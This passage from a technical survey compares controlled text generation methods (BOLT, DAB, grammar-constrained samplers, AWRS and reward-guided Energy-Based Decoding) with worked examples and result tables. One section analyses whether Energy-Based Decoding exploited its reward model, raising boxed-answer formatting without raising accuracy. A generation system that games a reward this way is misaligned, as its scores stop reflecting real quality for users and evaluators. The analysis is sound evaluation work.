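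An infilling test has no classifier, so it avoids the question of classifier weights. GPT-2 Large generated a sentence around three fixed words, such as "shown", "could" and "far" in the fourth, seventh and tenth positions. Every sampler keeps these words in place, so only the quality of the rest can differ. The researchers generated four texts for each of 43 sets of words taken from old books.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
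|---|---|---|
| Original human sentences | 57.4 | 0.99 |
| MuCoLa | 95.4 | 0.99 |
| Voronoi Langevin | 79.1 | 1.00 |
| SVS | 77.2 | 0.99 |
| p-NCG | 71.5 | 0.99 |
| p-NCG + GwL | 55.1 | 0.99 |

The samplers rank in much the same order as on the topic task, which supports the view that better sampling itself improved the text. The large differences in diversity have disappeared. Du and colleagues attribute the high diversity scores to the variety of the fixed words, but the different definitions of diversity may also have inflated the earlier gap. The human sentences are only an approximate standard, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages and assigns lower probability to the prose of old books.

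Neither study varied the classifier weight while keeping a faithful sampler fixed. Their results therefore show that better sampling helped with energies that happened to work well, but not what a faithful sampler would return from a badly weighted energy. These constraints rarely force a choice between control and grammar, because naming a type of food takes only a word or two and GPT-2 often writes positive text anyway. Testing a harder constraint at several weights would be more likely to reveal an energy that assigns lower values to bad text than to good text.

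## BOLT and Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing: steering left-to-right generation

COLD and MuCoLa revise every position of a draft at once, so the energy has to make the words fit together. COLD's output stayed grammatical largely because GPT-2 restricted the candidates in a final left-to-right pass. BOLT (Biases Over LogiTs) and Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB) instead have GPT-2 generate the whole text from left to right, repeatedly, and use the energy only to shape a bias added to GPT-2's token scores. The experiments with both systems used GPT-2 Large and mostly texts of 12 to 50 tokens.

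### Tuning a bias in BOLT

*BOLT*, by Liu, Khalifa and Wang, computes the scores for position t as

scores = GPT-2's scores + wₜ × biasₜ

The program picks the token with the highest score, feeds it back to GPT-2 and moves to the next position. After the last token, it computes the energy of the finished text, uses its gradient to adjust the biases at all positions, and generates the text again.

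Changing one token also changes what follows it. If the bias turns "The chicken is dry" into "The chicken is great", GPT-2 generates all the later words conditioned on "great". MuCoLa would have to revise those words in separate updates.

Picking the highest-scoring token has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the bias usually leaves the text unchanged. BOLT therefore uses a straight-through estimator. During generation, it represents each chosen token by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that token and 0 for every other. When computing gradients, it treats this vector as if it were the scores themselves. The gradient then indicates which scores to raise, even if a small increase would not change the text.

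If "dry" scores 5.0 and "great" scores 4.2 at a position, and the bias has a weight of 1, the text changes only when the bias favours "great" by more than 0.8. MuCoLa's projection would discard a smaller update, but BOLT keeps its bias between rounds, so small updates add up. To save memory, BOLT tunes a vector of 1,280 numbers at each position and uses GPT-2's output layer to turn them into 50,257 biases.

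The weight wₜ falls steadily through the text, from almost 1 at the first token to 0 at the last. An early bias affects every later word, so later positions need less steering. Liu, Khalifa and Wang compared four schedules on 50-token texts with a required sentiment:

| Weight at position t of L | Right sentiment, external classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, t/L | 72.0% | 4.80 |
| Falling, 1 − t/L | 79.7% | 7.43 |
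| Constant, 1 | 78.7% | 8.88 |
| Learned for each position | 79.3% | 9.30 |

The falling, constant and learned schedules differ by only a point in sentiment, so the falling schedule's main advantage is its lower perplexity.

### A weak fluency term and no temperature

BOLT's energy has a constraint term with a weight of 1 and a fluency term with a weight of 0.1, which the researchers chose by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For sentiment and toxicity, the constraint term is minus the classifier's probability. The fluency term is minus the sum of the tokens' probabilities under GPT-2 Large, without the usual logarithm.

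Leaving out the logarithm makes the penalty for a bad word very small. Replacing a token that has a probability of 0.3 with one that has a probability of 0.0001 raises BOLT's energy by only 0.03. With log-probabilities and the same weight, it would rise by 0.8. A gain of just over 3 percentage points in the classifier's probability is therefore enough to offset the penalty for a nonsensical word. BOLT's fluency must come mostly from GPT-2's own scores during generation, as long as the bias does not outweigh them.

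BOLT is also an optimiser rather than a sampler. It updates the biases with Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate's gradient by its recent size. According to the original paper, the biases start at small random values and the updates add no noise, although Pynadath and Zhang describe BOLT as using Adam with Gaussian noise. Without noise, there is no effective temperature, and the energy does not determine how often each text appears.

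With Adam, the learning rate roughly limits how far each coordinate can move in a round. At BOLT's rate of 0.025, each of the 1,280 numbers can move by about 0.2 in eight rounds and about 2.5 in a hundred. No term in the energy penalises a large bias, so the number of rounds implicitly limits the constraint's strength.

### BOLT's results

For sentiment control, each system continued 15 prompts with both positive and negative text, for a total of 1,800 continuations. BOLT ran for eight rounds and returned the text with the lowest energy.

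| System | Internal classifier | External classifier | Perplexity | Tokens per second | Judged most fluent | Right sentiment, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 61.5% | 55.1% | 9.09 | 2.04 | – | – |
| MuCoLa | 93.2% | 86.6% | 11.36 | 0.80 | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Mix-and-Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 66.75 | 1.62 | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 8.12 | 13.79 | 74.4% | 56.7% |

BOLT was about 7 times as fast as COLD and 17 times as fast as MuCoLa. Annotators compared one text each from MuCoLa, Mix-and-Match and BOLT, and usually chose BOLT's as the most fluent. Given the prompt "The chicken", MuCoLa's text fell into repetition ("very, very, very, very"), while BOLT's described chicken skin as "a wonderful source of protein". But MuCoLa controlled sentiment better according to both the external classifier and the annotators, who could also label a text neutral.

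Part of BOLT's lead in fluency probably comes from two features of its decoding that don't depend on the energy. BOLT always takes the highest-scoring token, which makes the text predictable and lowers its perplexity. Such text often falls into loops, but BOLT also uses a repetition penalty that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

In the toxicity test, BOLT stopped as soon as the internal classifier's toxicity probability fell below 0.01. Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 11.1 per cent of prompts with BOLT, compared with 14.2 per cent with MuCoLa and 30.7 per cent with plain GPT-2. Annotators labelled nearly equal shares of the steered systems' texts toxic, at 15.5 per cent for BOLT, 16.0 per cent for MuCoLa and 16.9 per cent for COLD. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi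 and Belz, 2026) later re-evaluated BOLT and 11 other systems and found mostly worse results than the original papers reported.

BOLT's perplexity was higher in the keyword experiment where it had to run for longer. When a text needed only one of four topic words, BOLT always succeeded, with a perplexity of 8.94. CommonGen requires every word in a set, 4.5 on average, and BOLT could use up to 100 rounds. It included 99.2 per cent of the words, but its perplexity was 34.63, higher than MuCoLa's 25.94 and COLD's 18.55.

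Liu, Khalifa and Wang attribute this to the extra rounds, which disrupt GPT-2's original output, and they report that BOLT struggles with more than three keywords. The growth of the bias is consistent with their explanation, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the rounds from the difficulty of the task, because the hardest keyword sets also need the most rounds.

### The discrete Langevin proposal

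DAB replaces BOLT's accumulating bias with a sequence of real tokens, chosen using a proposal from *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022).

A Langevin update draws the new point from a normal distribution centred a short way down the energy gradient. Zhang and colleagues use the same density formula but restrict it to a discrete set of points and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The result has a separate softmax for each position, as does Du and colleagues' p-NCG sampler, but p-NCG measures distances between embeddings.

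For text, Zhang and colleagues use one-hot vectors. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the quantity to be maximised with respect to the entry for token j, and let c be the current token. With step size α, the softmax scores are

score of staying at c = 0

score of changing to j = ½(gⱼ − g_c) − 1/α

The squared distance between any two different one-hot vectors is 2, so the distance term is 1/α for every replacement token. The step size therefore controls how often a token changes, while the gradient alone determines which token replaces it. With GPT-2's vocabulary and equal gradients, a position would stay unchanged half the time at a step size of about 0.09. At a step size of 1, it would change almost every time, because the other 50,256 tokens would have a far higher combined probability than the current one.

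Like MuCoLa's update, the proposal uses the energy's gradient but not its value, so it needs a Metropolis–Hastings test to be exact even though it works with discrete values.

Zhang and colleagues tested the proposal by using it with BERT to fill in blanks. Over 50 steps, its text was much more varied than that of Gibbs sampling, which changes one word at a time, but overlapped slightly less with real text. For a baseball sentence with two blanks, four of the five printed Gibbs samples include "all of which he started", while the new sampler's five answers all differ. Changing both blanks together makes it easier to reach a different combination that still makes sense.

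### DAB's joint distribution

DAB works with two sequences of equal length. The response Y is the text it may return, and the bias sequence B is a list of tokens that steer the response. Pynadath and Zhang define their joint distribution for a prompt X as

P(Y, B | X) ∝ P_LM(Y | X, B) × exp(f(B | X))

where f is higher when the constraint is better satisfied, and P_LM is the language model's distribution over responses when B steers it. In the usual weighted sum, the constraint scores the text itself. Here it scores B, and the response inherits the required property only through the steering.

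Adding up over all bias sequences gives the distribution of the response alone:

P(Y | X) = sum over B of P_LM(Y | X, B) × exp(f(B | X)) / Z

This is a mixture of steered language models rather than a product of the language model and the constraint, so a response that badly violates the constraint can still be probable if the steering is too weak.

The formula also makes the probability of B depend only on f, because the probabilities of all responses for any given B add up to 1. An exact sampler could therefore draw B from exp(f) without using the language model, and then generate a response. These samples of B would probably be gibberish, like Mix-and-Match's output when the energy contained only a classifier. A response guided by gibberish is unlikely to be good, though Pynadath and Zhang accept that B need not be fluent because it serves only as a guide.

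DAB avoids this problem because it does not sample the joint distribution exactly. In each round, B starts as a copy of the current response and takes a single step, so it stays related to fluent text. The step may use only GPT-2's 250 most probable tokens at each position. DAB also generates the response by taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of sampling. These choices keep the text readable, even though the stated distribution does not require readable text.

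### One round of DAB

The first response is GPT-2's ordinary highest-scoring continuation. Each round then has two parts. To choose the bias tokens, DAB copies the response into B, computes the gradient of f, and draws a token for each position from

softmax over j of (gⱼ / τ), with a score of 0 for the current token

Here τ is a temperature that applies only to this choice. Pynadath and Zhang want large changes, so their formula omits the step-size term used by Zhang and colleagues. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on a small model of handwritten digits, dropping this term reduced the share of accepted proposals from 51 to 0.005 per cent. DAB has no acceptance test, so it can still make such moves, but the low acceptance rate suggests that they can match a target distribution very poorly.

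Take an invented vocabulary of four tokens for completing "The chicken is". The response currently contains "dry".

| Token | GPT-2's probability | Gradient g | Chance of becoming the bias token at τ = 0.1 | Squared distance from "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.60 | (current token) | 1% | 5 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.20 | 8% | 2 |
| great | 0.09 | 0.35 | 34% | 1 |
| superb | 0.01 | 0.40 | 57% | 0 |

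Suppose DAB draws "superb". In the second part of the round, GPT-2 writes the response again, and DAB penalises each candidate according to the squared distance between its embedding and that of the bias token:

score of token j = log P_LM(j) − w × r × (squared distance from j to the bias token)

The factor r rescales the list of distances to the same length, as a vector, as GPT-2's list of scores. In the example, the two lengths are 5.36 and 5.48, so r is 0.98. The choice then depends on w:

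| Weight w | Chosen token |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | dry |
| 0.24 to 1.23 | good |
| 1.23 to 2.25 | great |
| Above 2.25 | superb |

At a moderate weight, the bias towards "superb" leads GPT-2 to write "good", a related word to which it assigns a much higher probability. The distance penalty thus allows similar words, whereas a keyword constraint would require one exact token.

The normalisation also separates the strength of the steering from the scale of the constraint. For sentiment, f is the classifier's logit for the desired class minus its logit for the other class. Multiplying f by 10 would make DAB more likely to draw "superb" as the bias token, but would not increase the penalty on "dry" once DAB had drawn "superb". In COLD, the same change would make the constraint ten times as strong.

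DAB copies the new response into B and repeats the process. After the last round, it returns the response from any round with the highest f, as scored by the internal classifier.

To first order, the gain from changing token c to token j is gⱼ − g_c, but DAB's proposal formula, as printed, uses gⱼ and ignores g_c. Suppose the response now contains "great" and the gradients are the same as before. Changing it to "good" should then be about a fifth as likely as keeping it, but DAB's formula makes the change about seven times as likely. DAB therefore tends to keep moving, even from a good word to a worse one. Keeping the best draft limits the harm, and the extra movement may help DAB explore.

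### Bias weight, temperature and number of steps

| Setting | Sentiment | Toxicity | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias weight at the start of the text | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Proposal temperature τ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Candidates per position | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Rounds | 20 | 20 | 200 |

The bias weight falls to zero by the end of the text, as in BOLT. Pynadath and Zhang varied the weight, the temperature and the number of candidates separately. Raising the bias weight strengthened control but also raised perplexity, which they still consider reasonable when the bias is twice as large as GPT-2's scores. DAB therefore still has a trade-off between fluency and control, at least when the weight changes.

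Control was best at intermediate temperatures. In the four-token example, raising τ from 0.1 to 1 makes the choice nearly uniform, with each token's chance between 19 and 29 per cent. Lowering τ to 0.01 gives "superb" a chance of over 99 per cent, so DAB would keep trying the same word. An intermediate number of candidates also worked best. Too few gave DAB too few combinations to try, and too many weakened its control. Using 100 to 250 candidates worked fairly well on all tasks.

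Pynadath and Zhang did not vary the number of rounds in this study. They chose 20 for sentiment to match BOLT's running time. DAB returns the draft with the highest internal score, so extra rounds cannot lower that score. Extra rounds could still make the writing worse, because the selection ignores fluency.

To get good results on the keyword task, Pynadath and Zhang had to put an instruction to include the keywords before the prompt, which made those words more probable under GPT-2. The instruction was needed because their method limits the bias tokens to GPT-2's top 250 and fixes the size of the bias, which protects fluency but makes it hard to introduce an unlikely word. Giving BOLT the same instruction raised its success rate from 99.1 to 99.7 per cent but also raised its perplexity from 32.0 to 38.2.

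### How the two systems move

Pynadath and Zhang also followed both systems for 50 steps. They included a version of BOLT with DAB's normalisation, so that the size of the bias alone could not explain any difference in results.

DAB changed more tokens per step than either version of BOLT, and its number stayed steady while BOLT's declined. DAB also tried many more distinct tokens at each position. It therefore explores more, but more exploration does not necessarily make the text better. An optimiser should change fewer tokens as it converges, and a program that picked tokens at random would score very high on both measures.

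The perplexity of the drafts is more informative. It rose with further steps in normalised BOLT but stayed stable in DAB, so DAB can run longer without the early stopping that BOLT needs to limit this rise. However, the plot omits the original BOLT, and normalisation could itself harm BOLT because it enlarges the deliberately small starting biases to the full size of GPT-2's scores.

DAB processed 23.2 tokens per second and BOLT 9.5. BOLT has to backpropagate through GPT-2's generation of every token, while DAB only needs the gradient of the constraint at the finished text. In one profile, BOLT's most expensive gradient operation ran 3,098 times and the corresponding operation in DAB ran 74 times.

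These speeds include the tokens of every draft. With 20 rounds for DAB and 8 for BOLT, both produce about 1.2 tokens of final text per second, but DAB can examine about two and a half times as many drafts in the same time.

### Does continuous sampling cause the imbalance?

Pynadath and Zhang argue that energy-based methods balance fluency and constraints badly because they sample in a continuous space, and that tuning the weights cannot fully fix this. They contend that small continuous updates keep the sampler close to its current text, and that gradients in a continuous space are a poor guide to an energy defined on tokens.

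The problems with COLD's blends and MuCoLa's projection make this plausible. But BOLT also tunes continuous values, and its text is far more fluent than COLD's or MuCoLa's on most tasks. In Pynadath and Zhang's own sentiment test, BOLT was slightly more fluent than DAB, though its control was weaker. Left-to-right generation therefore seems to matter more for fluency than whether the bias is discrete.

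The comparison between BOLT and DAB cannot isolate the sampling space either, because the systems differ in many other ways:

| | BOLT | DAB |
|---|---|---|
| Bias between rounds | Accumulates | Starts again from the current response |
| Size of the bias | Can grow | Fixed relative to GPT-2's scores |
| Form of the bias | Can favour or penalise unrelated tokens | Favours tokens close to one chosen token |
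| Tokens the bias may favour | Whole vocabulary | Those near a token in GPT-2's top 250 |
| Fluency term | Weight of 0.1 | None in the constraint f |
| Random choices | At the start | In every round |

The experiments rule out a few simple explanations for the gap between BOLT and DAB. Neither the normalisation nor the keyword instruction made BOLT match DAB, and using the difference between logits as the constraint brought BOLT no substantial benefit. Pynadath and Zhang did not test whether BOLT's perplexity would stay stable if its bias were reset in every round. They argue that a reset would fail with continuous updates because these are too small to move far from the current text, but a continuous method can also take large steps.

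Du and colleagues provide better evidence that the sampler matters. Their samplers outperformed the continuous ones while keeping the ordinary summed energy and without generating from left to right, although the classifier weights may have differed. They attribute the improvement to sampling from the correct distribution. DAB uses discrete tokens but has no acceptance test, so correct sampling from its stated distribution cannot explain its good results.

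Ruling out poor weights as the cause would require running the continuous systems at many weights and comparing the best balance each could reach. The published comparisons use one configuration per system. Pynadath and Zhang also acknowledge that they have not tested DAB with several constraints at once, when weights are hardest to choose.

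## Sampling without text gradients: exact constraints and reward-guided decoding

Some requirements need no weight, because a text that fails them is useless however well it reads. A database rejects a query with a syntax error, for example. The constraint term for such a requirement can be 0 for valid texts and infinite for all others, and multiplying it by any positive weight changes nothing. Adding it to the language model's energy gives

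P(y | valid) = P(y) / (total probability of all valid texts)

for every valid text y, and 0 for every other text. Valid texts keep their relative probabilities, so there is no exchange rate between fluency and the constraint for the user to set.

Langevin dynamics cannot use a yes-or-no test as an energy term, because the test has no useful gradient. The methods below work with real tokens throughout. Their experiments mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, several times the size of GPT-2 XL, and some outputs were hundreds of tokens long.

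### Choosing what counts as valid

A hard constraint removes the weight, but the user still has to define which texts are valid. In the invented "The movie" example, suppose the classifier's probability of "positive" must be at least 0.5. Both the warm sentence and the praise words pass, but the warm sentence is about 3.3 million times as probable because its fluency energy is 15 lower. If the limit is 0.9, only the praise words pass, so a perfect sampler always returns them. MuCoLa's thresholds are between a hard constraint and a fixed weight, since the user sets a limit and the sampler adjusts weights to enforce it.

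A yes-or-no test also cannot express a graded preference. If a mildly positive review and a glowing one both pass, only the language model's probabilities distinguish them. A parser can often reject a half-written query because no ending would make it valid, but a sentiment classifier for complete texts cannot rule out anything early, so the program has to write whole drafts and discard the failures. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) present a sampler for grammars, the formal rules that define a valid program or data file, and consider gradient-based samplers better suited to soft or semantic constraints.

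### How masking distorts the probabilities

The usual way to enforce a grammar is masking. At each position, the program gives every token that would break the rules a probability of zero and rescales the rest. The finished texts are valid, but they can appear in the wrong proportions.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give an example with two-letter texts, of which only "aa" and "ba" are valid:

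| Text | Model's probability | Correct share | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| ab | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0.099 | 91.7% | 10% |
| bb | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The model starts with "a" 90 per cent of the time and almost always follows it with "b". Masking blocks "ab" only at the second letter, after the model has already written "a". Similarly, in ordinary prose, if no word may exceed five letters, a masked model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue.

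The error can be calculated from Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at a position. Z is 1 at the first letter of both texts, then 0.01 at the second letter of "aa" and 0.99 at the second letter of "ba". Multiplying a text's Z values together gives a weight W that corrects the error. Masking produces "aa" with probability 0.9 and "ba" with probability 0.1. Multiplying these by their weights gives 0.009 and 0.099, the model's original probabilities for the two texts.

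Rejection sampling on complete texts avoids the distortion but can be very slow. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 samples matched their grammar.

### Metropolis–Hastings on valid texts

The sampler of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues starts from a masked sample. At each step it cuts the current text w at some position, keeps the part before the cut, and samples a new ending from the masked model. Every candidate w′ is therefore valid, and the sampler applies the usual Metropolis–Hastings test using the model's ordinary probability P. The constraint does not appear in the acceptance rule because both w and w′ satisfy it.

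If the sampler always cuts at the start, it proposes each text with its masked probability, P divided by W. The acceptance probability then reduces to min{1, W(w′)/W(w)}. In the two-letter example, the sampler always accepts a change from "aa" to "ba" and accepts the reverse one time in 99. Masking proposes "ba" 10 per cent of the time and "aa" 90 per cent, so each step turns "aa" into "ba" with probability 0.1 and "ba" into "aa" with probability 0.009. In the long run "ba" is 11 times as common as "aa", which is correct. But ten steps only reduce the share of "aa" from 90 to 34 per cent, while the correct share is 8.3 per cent.

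The paper proves that the output distribution converges to the correct one and that an extra step never makes it worse, provided that the sampler sometimes cuts at the start. The proof gives no rate of convergence. It also assumes that the masked model can produce every valid text, but the listed settings include nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9, which drops the least probable tokens. If the proposals used this cutoff, the sampler could not produce some valid texts.

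The researchers compared three ways of choosing the cut, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten steps. On benchmark tasks, they measured how much closer the samples came to the correct distribution than masked samples did. They also gave 100 generated files to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by altering example inputs, and measured how many branches of the tested software it reached within an hour.

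| Where the sampler cuts | Reduction in divergence from the target | SQLite branches reached | XML parser branches reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only, no further steps | – | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| At a random position | 2.11 times | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| More often where the model is uncertain | 2.42 times | 33.7% | 12.8% |
| Always at the start | 5.07 times | 32.4% | 12.0% |

All three versions also came closer to the target than ASAp, an earlier method that learns from failed samples which beginnings cannot lead to valid output. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the factors between them, because the researchers could measure the divergence only up to an unknown added constant.

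Starting from scratch worked best on divergence, although it reuses none of the current text. The two-letter example suggests why. Only a cut at the start can turn "aa" into "ba", so any later cut wastes a step when the error is in the first choice.

For the fuzzer, however, the version that always started again was the least useful of the three, though the differences were small. The samples closest to the model's distribution were therefore not the most useful. The paper suggests that this may be because revising uncertain passages yields many variants of one file. Exact sampling draws valid texts according to the model's probabilities, which may not match the user's preferences.

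Ten restarts require generating eleven texts to return one. That is far fewer than the roughly 250 attempts rejection sampling would need for each valid SQLite script, but the result is only approximately correct. The evidence comes from one model, and the fuzzing tests cover two pieces of software with one prompt each.

### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Masking also requires a lot of computation when the constraint is an arbitrary program, such as a simulation of a plan. The program must check every token in the vocabulary at every position, and modern vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) checks only the tokens it draws.

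At each position, the program draws a token from the model's ordinary distribution and checks it. If the token is invalid, the program removes it from the distribution and draws again. It adds the first valid token to the text. This gives exactly the same distribution as masking, so it needs the same correction, but the program can no longer compute Z because it has not checked every token.

It therefore estimates Z by drawing on until it finds a second valid token, which may be the same as the first. The estimate is

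estimate of Z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where n counts the rejected tokens in both rounds and ψ is the total original probability of those rejected in the first round. Suppose there is one invalid token with probability 0.6 and one valid token with probability 0.4, so that Z is 0.4:

| Course of the draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection in either round | 0.16 | 1 |
| Rejection in the second round | 0.24 | 0.5 |
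| Rejection in the first round | 0.60 | 0.2 |

The individual estimates are wrong, but their average, 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.4, is correct. Lipkin and colleagues prove that this always holds, and the next stage requires only that the average be correct.

That stage is sequential Monte Carlo. The program writes several texts in parallel and, after every token, multiplies each text's weight by the new estimate. When the weights become very unequal, it copies heavily weighted texts and drops light ones, so a text heading for a dead end tends to disappear before it is finished.

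The correction becomes exact only as the number of texts grows large. With five texts in the two-letter example, all five begin with "a" in 59 per cent of runs, which leaves no "ba" to copy. Even with exact weights, the program would return "aa" in about 60 per cent of runs instead of 8.3 per cent.

### Why the cost depends on the divergence

A simpler version that does not remove rejected tokens needs 1/Z draws on average to find a valid one. The constraint multiplies every valid token's probability by 1/Z, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the constrained distribution from the unconstrained one is −log Z. The expected number of draws is the exponential of this divergence. If the model already puts nearly all its probability on valid tokens, Z is near 1 and one draw usually suffices.

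Removing rejected tokens weakens this dependence. If the valid tokens have total probability Z, an invalid token with probability p is drawn before any valid one with probability p / (p + Z). An invalid token is therefore likely to require a check only if it is at least about as probable as all the valid tokens combined. When Z is 0.001 and a single invalid token has the remaining 0.999, the first round takes about 2 checks instead of 1,000. When the remaining probability is split equally among 99,900 invalid tokens, the first round takes about 990 checks, so removal barely helps.

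Language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, so in a pattern-matching test AWRS typically checked only two or three tokens per position, including those for the estimate. Without the estimate, the sampler took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, and was about as accurate. The method runs faster when the model is better at predicting valid text.

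The main experiments used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The last two columns give the scores for ten complete drafts, with the invalid ones discarded, and for AWRS with five texts.

| Task | Plain model | Local sampler, no weights | Ten drafts, checked | AWRS, five texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON data files | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
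| Stating an agent's goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules (drug-likeness, 0 to 1) | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Matching a text pattern | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The weights helped most in stating goals, where a partial answer can pass the check even if it has no valid ending. They made no real difference for molecules and patterns, where the check allows a beginning only if some valid ending exists. The uncorrected proportions could still have been wrong for molecules and patterns. Masking distorts the two-letter example even though its check is equally strict, and a score for validity or drug-likeness would not necessarily reveal such a distortion.

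AWRS took about three to seven times as long as the plain model on most tasks, and 2.5 times as long on goals. On database queries it took 5.3 seconds, about twice the 2.8 seconds for ten checked drafts, and scored less than one point higher.

### Energy-Based Decoding: a reward with a weight

Helpfulness and good style are matters of degree, so a sampler that pursues them needs a score and a weight again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, take the score from a reward model, a network that rates complete answers. Their system, Energy-Based Decoding (EBD), steers base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training in following instructions. For a prompt x and answer y, the energy is

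E(y) = −log p(y | x) − β × S(y)

where p is the base model and β is the reward's weight. The program writes four answers, and S(y) is the number of standard deviations by which the reward of y exceeds their average.

The chain starts from the best of the four. In each of 12 steps, the program divides the current answer into 12 blocks, picks a boundary at random, and has the base model rewrite everything after it. The two answers share their beginning, so the ratio of their probabilities under the model is the ratio for the endings alone. The proposal correction contains the same ratio upside down, and the two cancel. The acceptance probability is simply

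min{ 1, exp(β × (S(y′) − S(y))) }

The target still includes the fluency term. It acts through the proposals, which the base model generates in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them.

The cancellation requires each cut to be equally likely before and after the change, but the paper describes blocks that depend on the answer's length. A 120-token answer has a boundary at token 50. If the rewrite shortens it to 84 tokens, the boundaries fall at multiples of 7, so the sampler can't cut at token 50 to reverse the move. The implementation is therefore probably not an exact sampler, even apart from its short chain.

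At the chosen β of 3.5, the program accepts an answer one standard deviation worse about 3 per cent of the time. Measuring rewards in standard deviations lets the same β work for reward models with different scales, but the effective weight of the reward then depends on four random drafts. One further point of reward lowers the energy by about 3 if the drafts' rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but by more than 40 if they are 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6.

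Wang and colleagues compared EBD with direct sampling and with Power Sampling, the method of *Reasoning with Sampling*. Power Sampling uses no reward and raises the probability of each complete answer to a power. As Dai and Du explain, this differs from sampling each token at a low temperature. Suppose token A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the token probabilities favours B by 0.36 to 0.16, but squaring the answers' probabilities and then adding them up for each token favours A by 0.16 to 0.12.

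The scores below average three benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, and the times are seconds per question.

| Base model | Direct: score | Power Sampling: score | EBD: score | Direct: time | Power Sampling: time | EBD: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.262 | 6 | 383 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.168 | 8 | 1,167 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.557 | 10 | 343 | 94 |
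| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.544 | 0.622 | 0.632 | 12 | 477 | 128 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.538 | 28 | 1,482 | 626 |

EBD improved every model and was faster than Power Sampling, but it took 8 to 22 times as long as direct sampling, and 20 to 35 times as long on open-ended tasks. Its largest gain on the open-ended tasks was on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, where Qwen3-8B-Base's score rose from 8.8 to 44.5.

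Sequential Monte Carlo can also handle graded rewards. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's probabilities with rewards for partial texts and reports improvements of up to 54.9 per cent over the base model on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

### Did EBD exploit the reward model?

Wang and colleagues argue that keeping the base model in the energy reduces the risk of answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. They did not test this directly, for example by raising β until independent scores fell while rewards kept rising. They tried only values from 3 to 5 and found little variation between 3 and 4.5.

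A higher reward can mostly reflect better formatting, most clearly on a mathematics test that requires the final answer in a box. EBD raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs containing a box from 3.5 to 31.0 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent, so nearly all the additional boxes must have held wrong answers. When the same model had received some instruction training, EBD raised the share of boxed answers by 18 to 22 percentage points and accuracy by 9 to 10, so the reward corresponded better to correctness. The mismatch in the first case does not prove that EBD exploited the reward model, which may reasonably score a tidy wrong answer above rambling text.

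One printed answer to a physics question scored 7.3 standard deviations above the average of its starting drafts, but it consists of a single boxed letter with no calculation. The letter is correct, though a random guess among four options would be correct a quarter of the time.

Other results are evidence against severe exploitation of the reward model. EBD raised every model's score on HumanEval, which tests answers by running the code, so formatting that merely raises the reward score cannot help them pass. Varying the reward model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters made no consistent difference. If the small model's errors were doing much damage, a larger one should have helped, but the smallest gave the best HumanEval score with all three base models tested.

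The short chain also limits the damage, because EBD examines at most 16 answers, all written by the base model. In the "The movie" example, the model would write the praise words about once in 70 million drafts. At a sentiment weight of 50, a perfect sampler returns them almost every time, but a chain with 12 proposals would practically never find them. EBD's fluency may therefore depend more on its proposals and small number of steps than on a well-chosen β, and a much longer chain could produce worse text at the same weight.

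The comparison also omits the obvious baseline of drawing 16 independent answers and returning the one with the highest reward. In at least two of the printed examples, the chain accepted no change, so the final answer was the best of the first four. In the search over settings, enlarging that initial pool to 25 answers gave 81.4 per cent accuracy, while the best values of β and of the number of steps reached 79.2. Picking the best of several answers may therefore account for much of the improvement, as it may in COLD.

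## Several systems on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a system and chose its tests. Two later studies ran several systems under one protocol. Pynadath and Zhang compared their own DAB with MuCoLa, COLD, BOLT and LM-Steer. LM-Steer learns from labelled text how to shift a model's word embeddings towards a property. Lorandi and Belz compared twelve systems by other researchers, including BOLT. Apart from two large prompted models, the systems used models roughly the size of GPT-2, and most wrote 50 tokens or fewer.

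### Five systems in the DAB study

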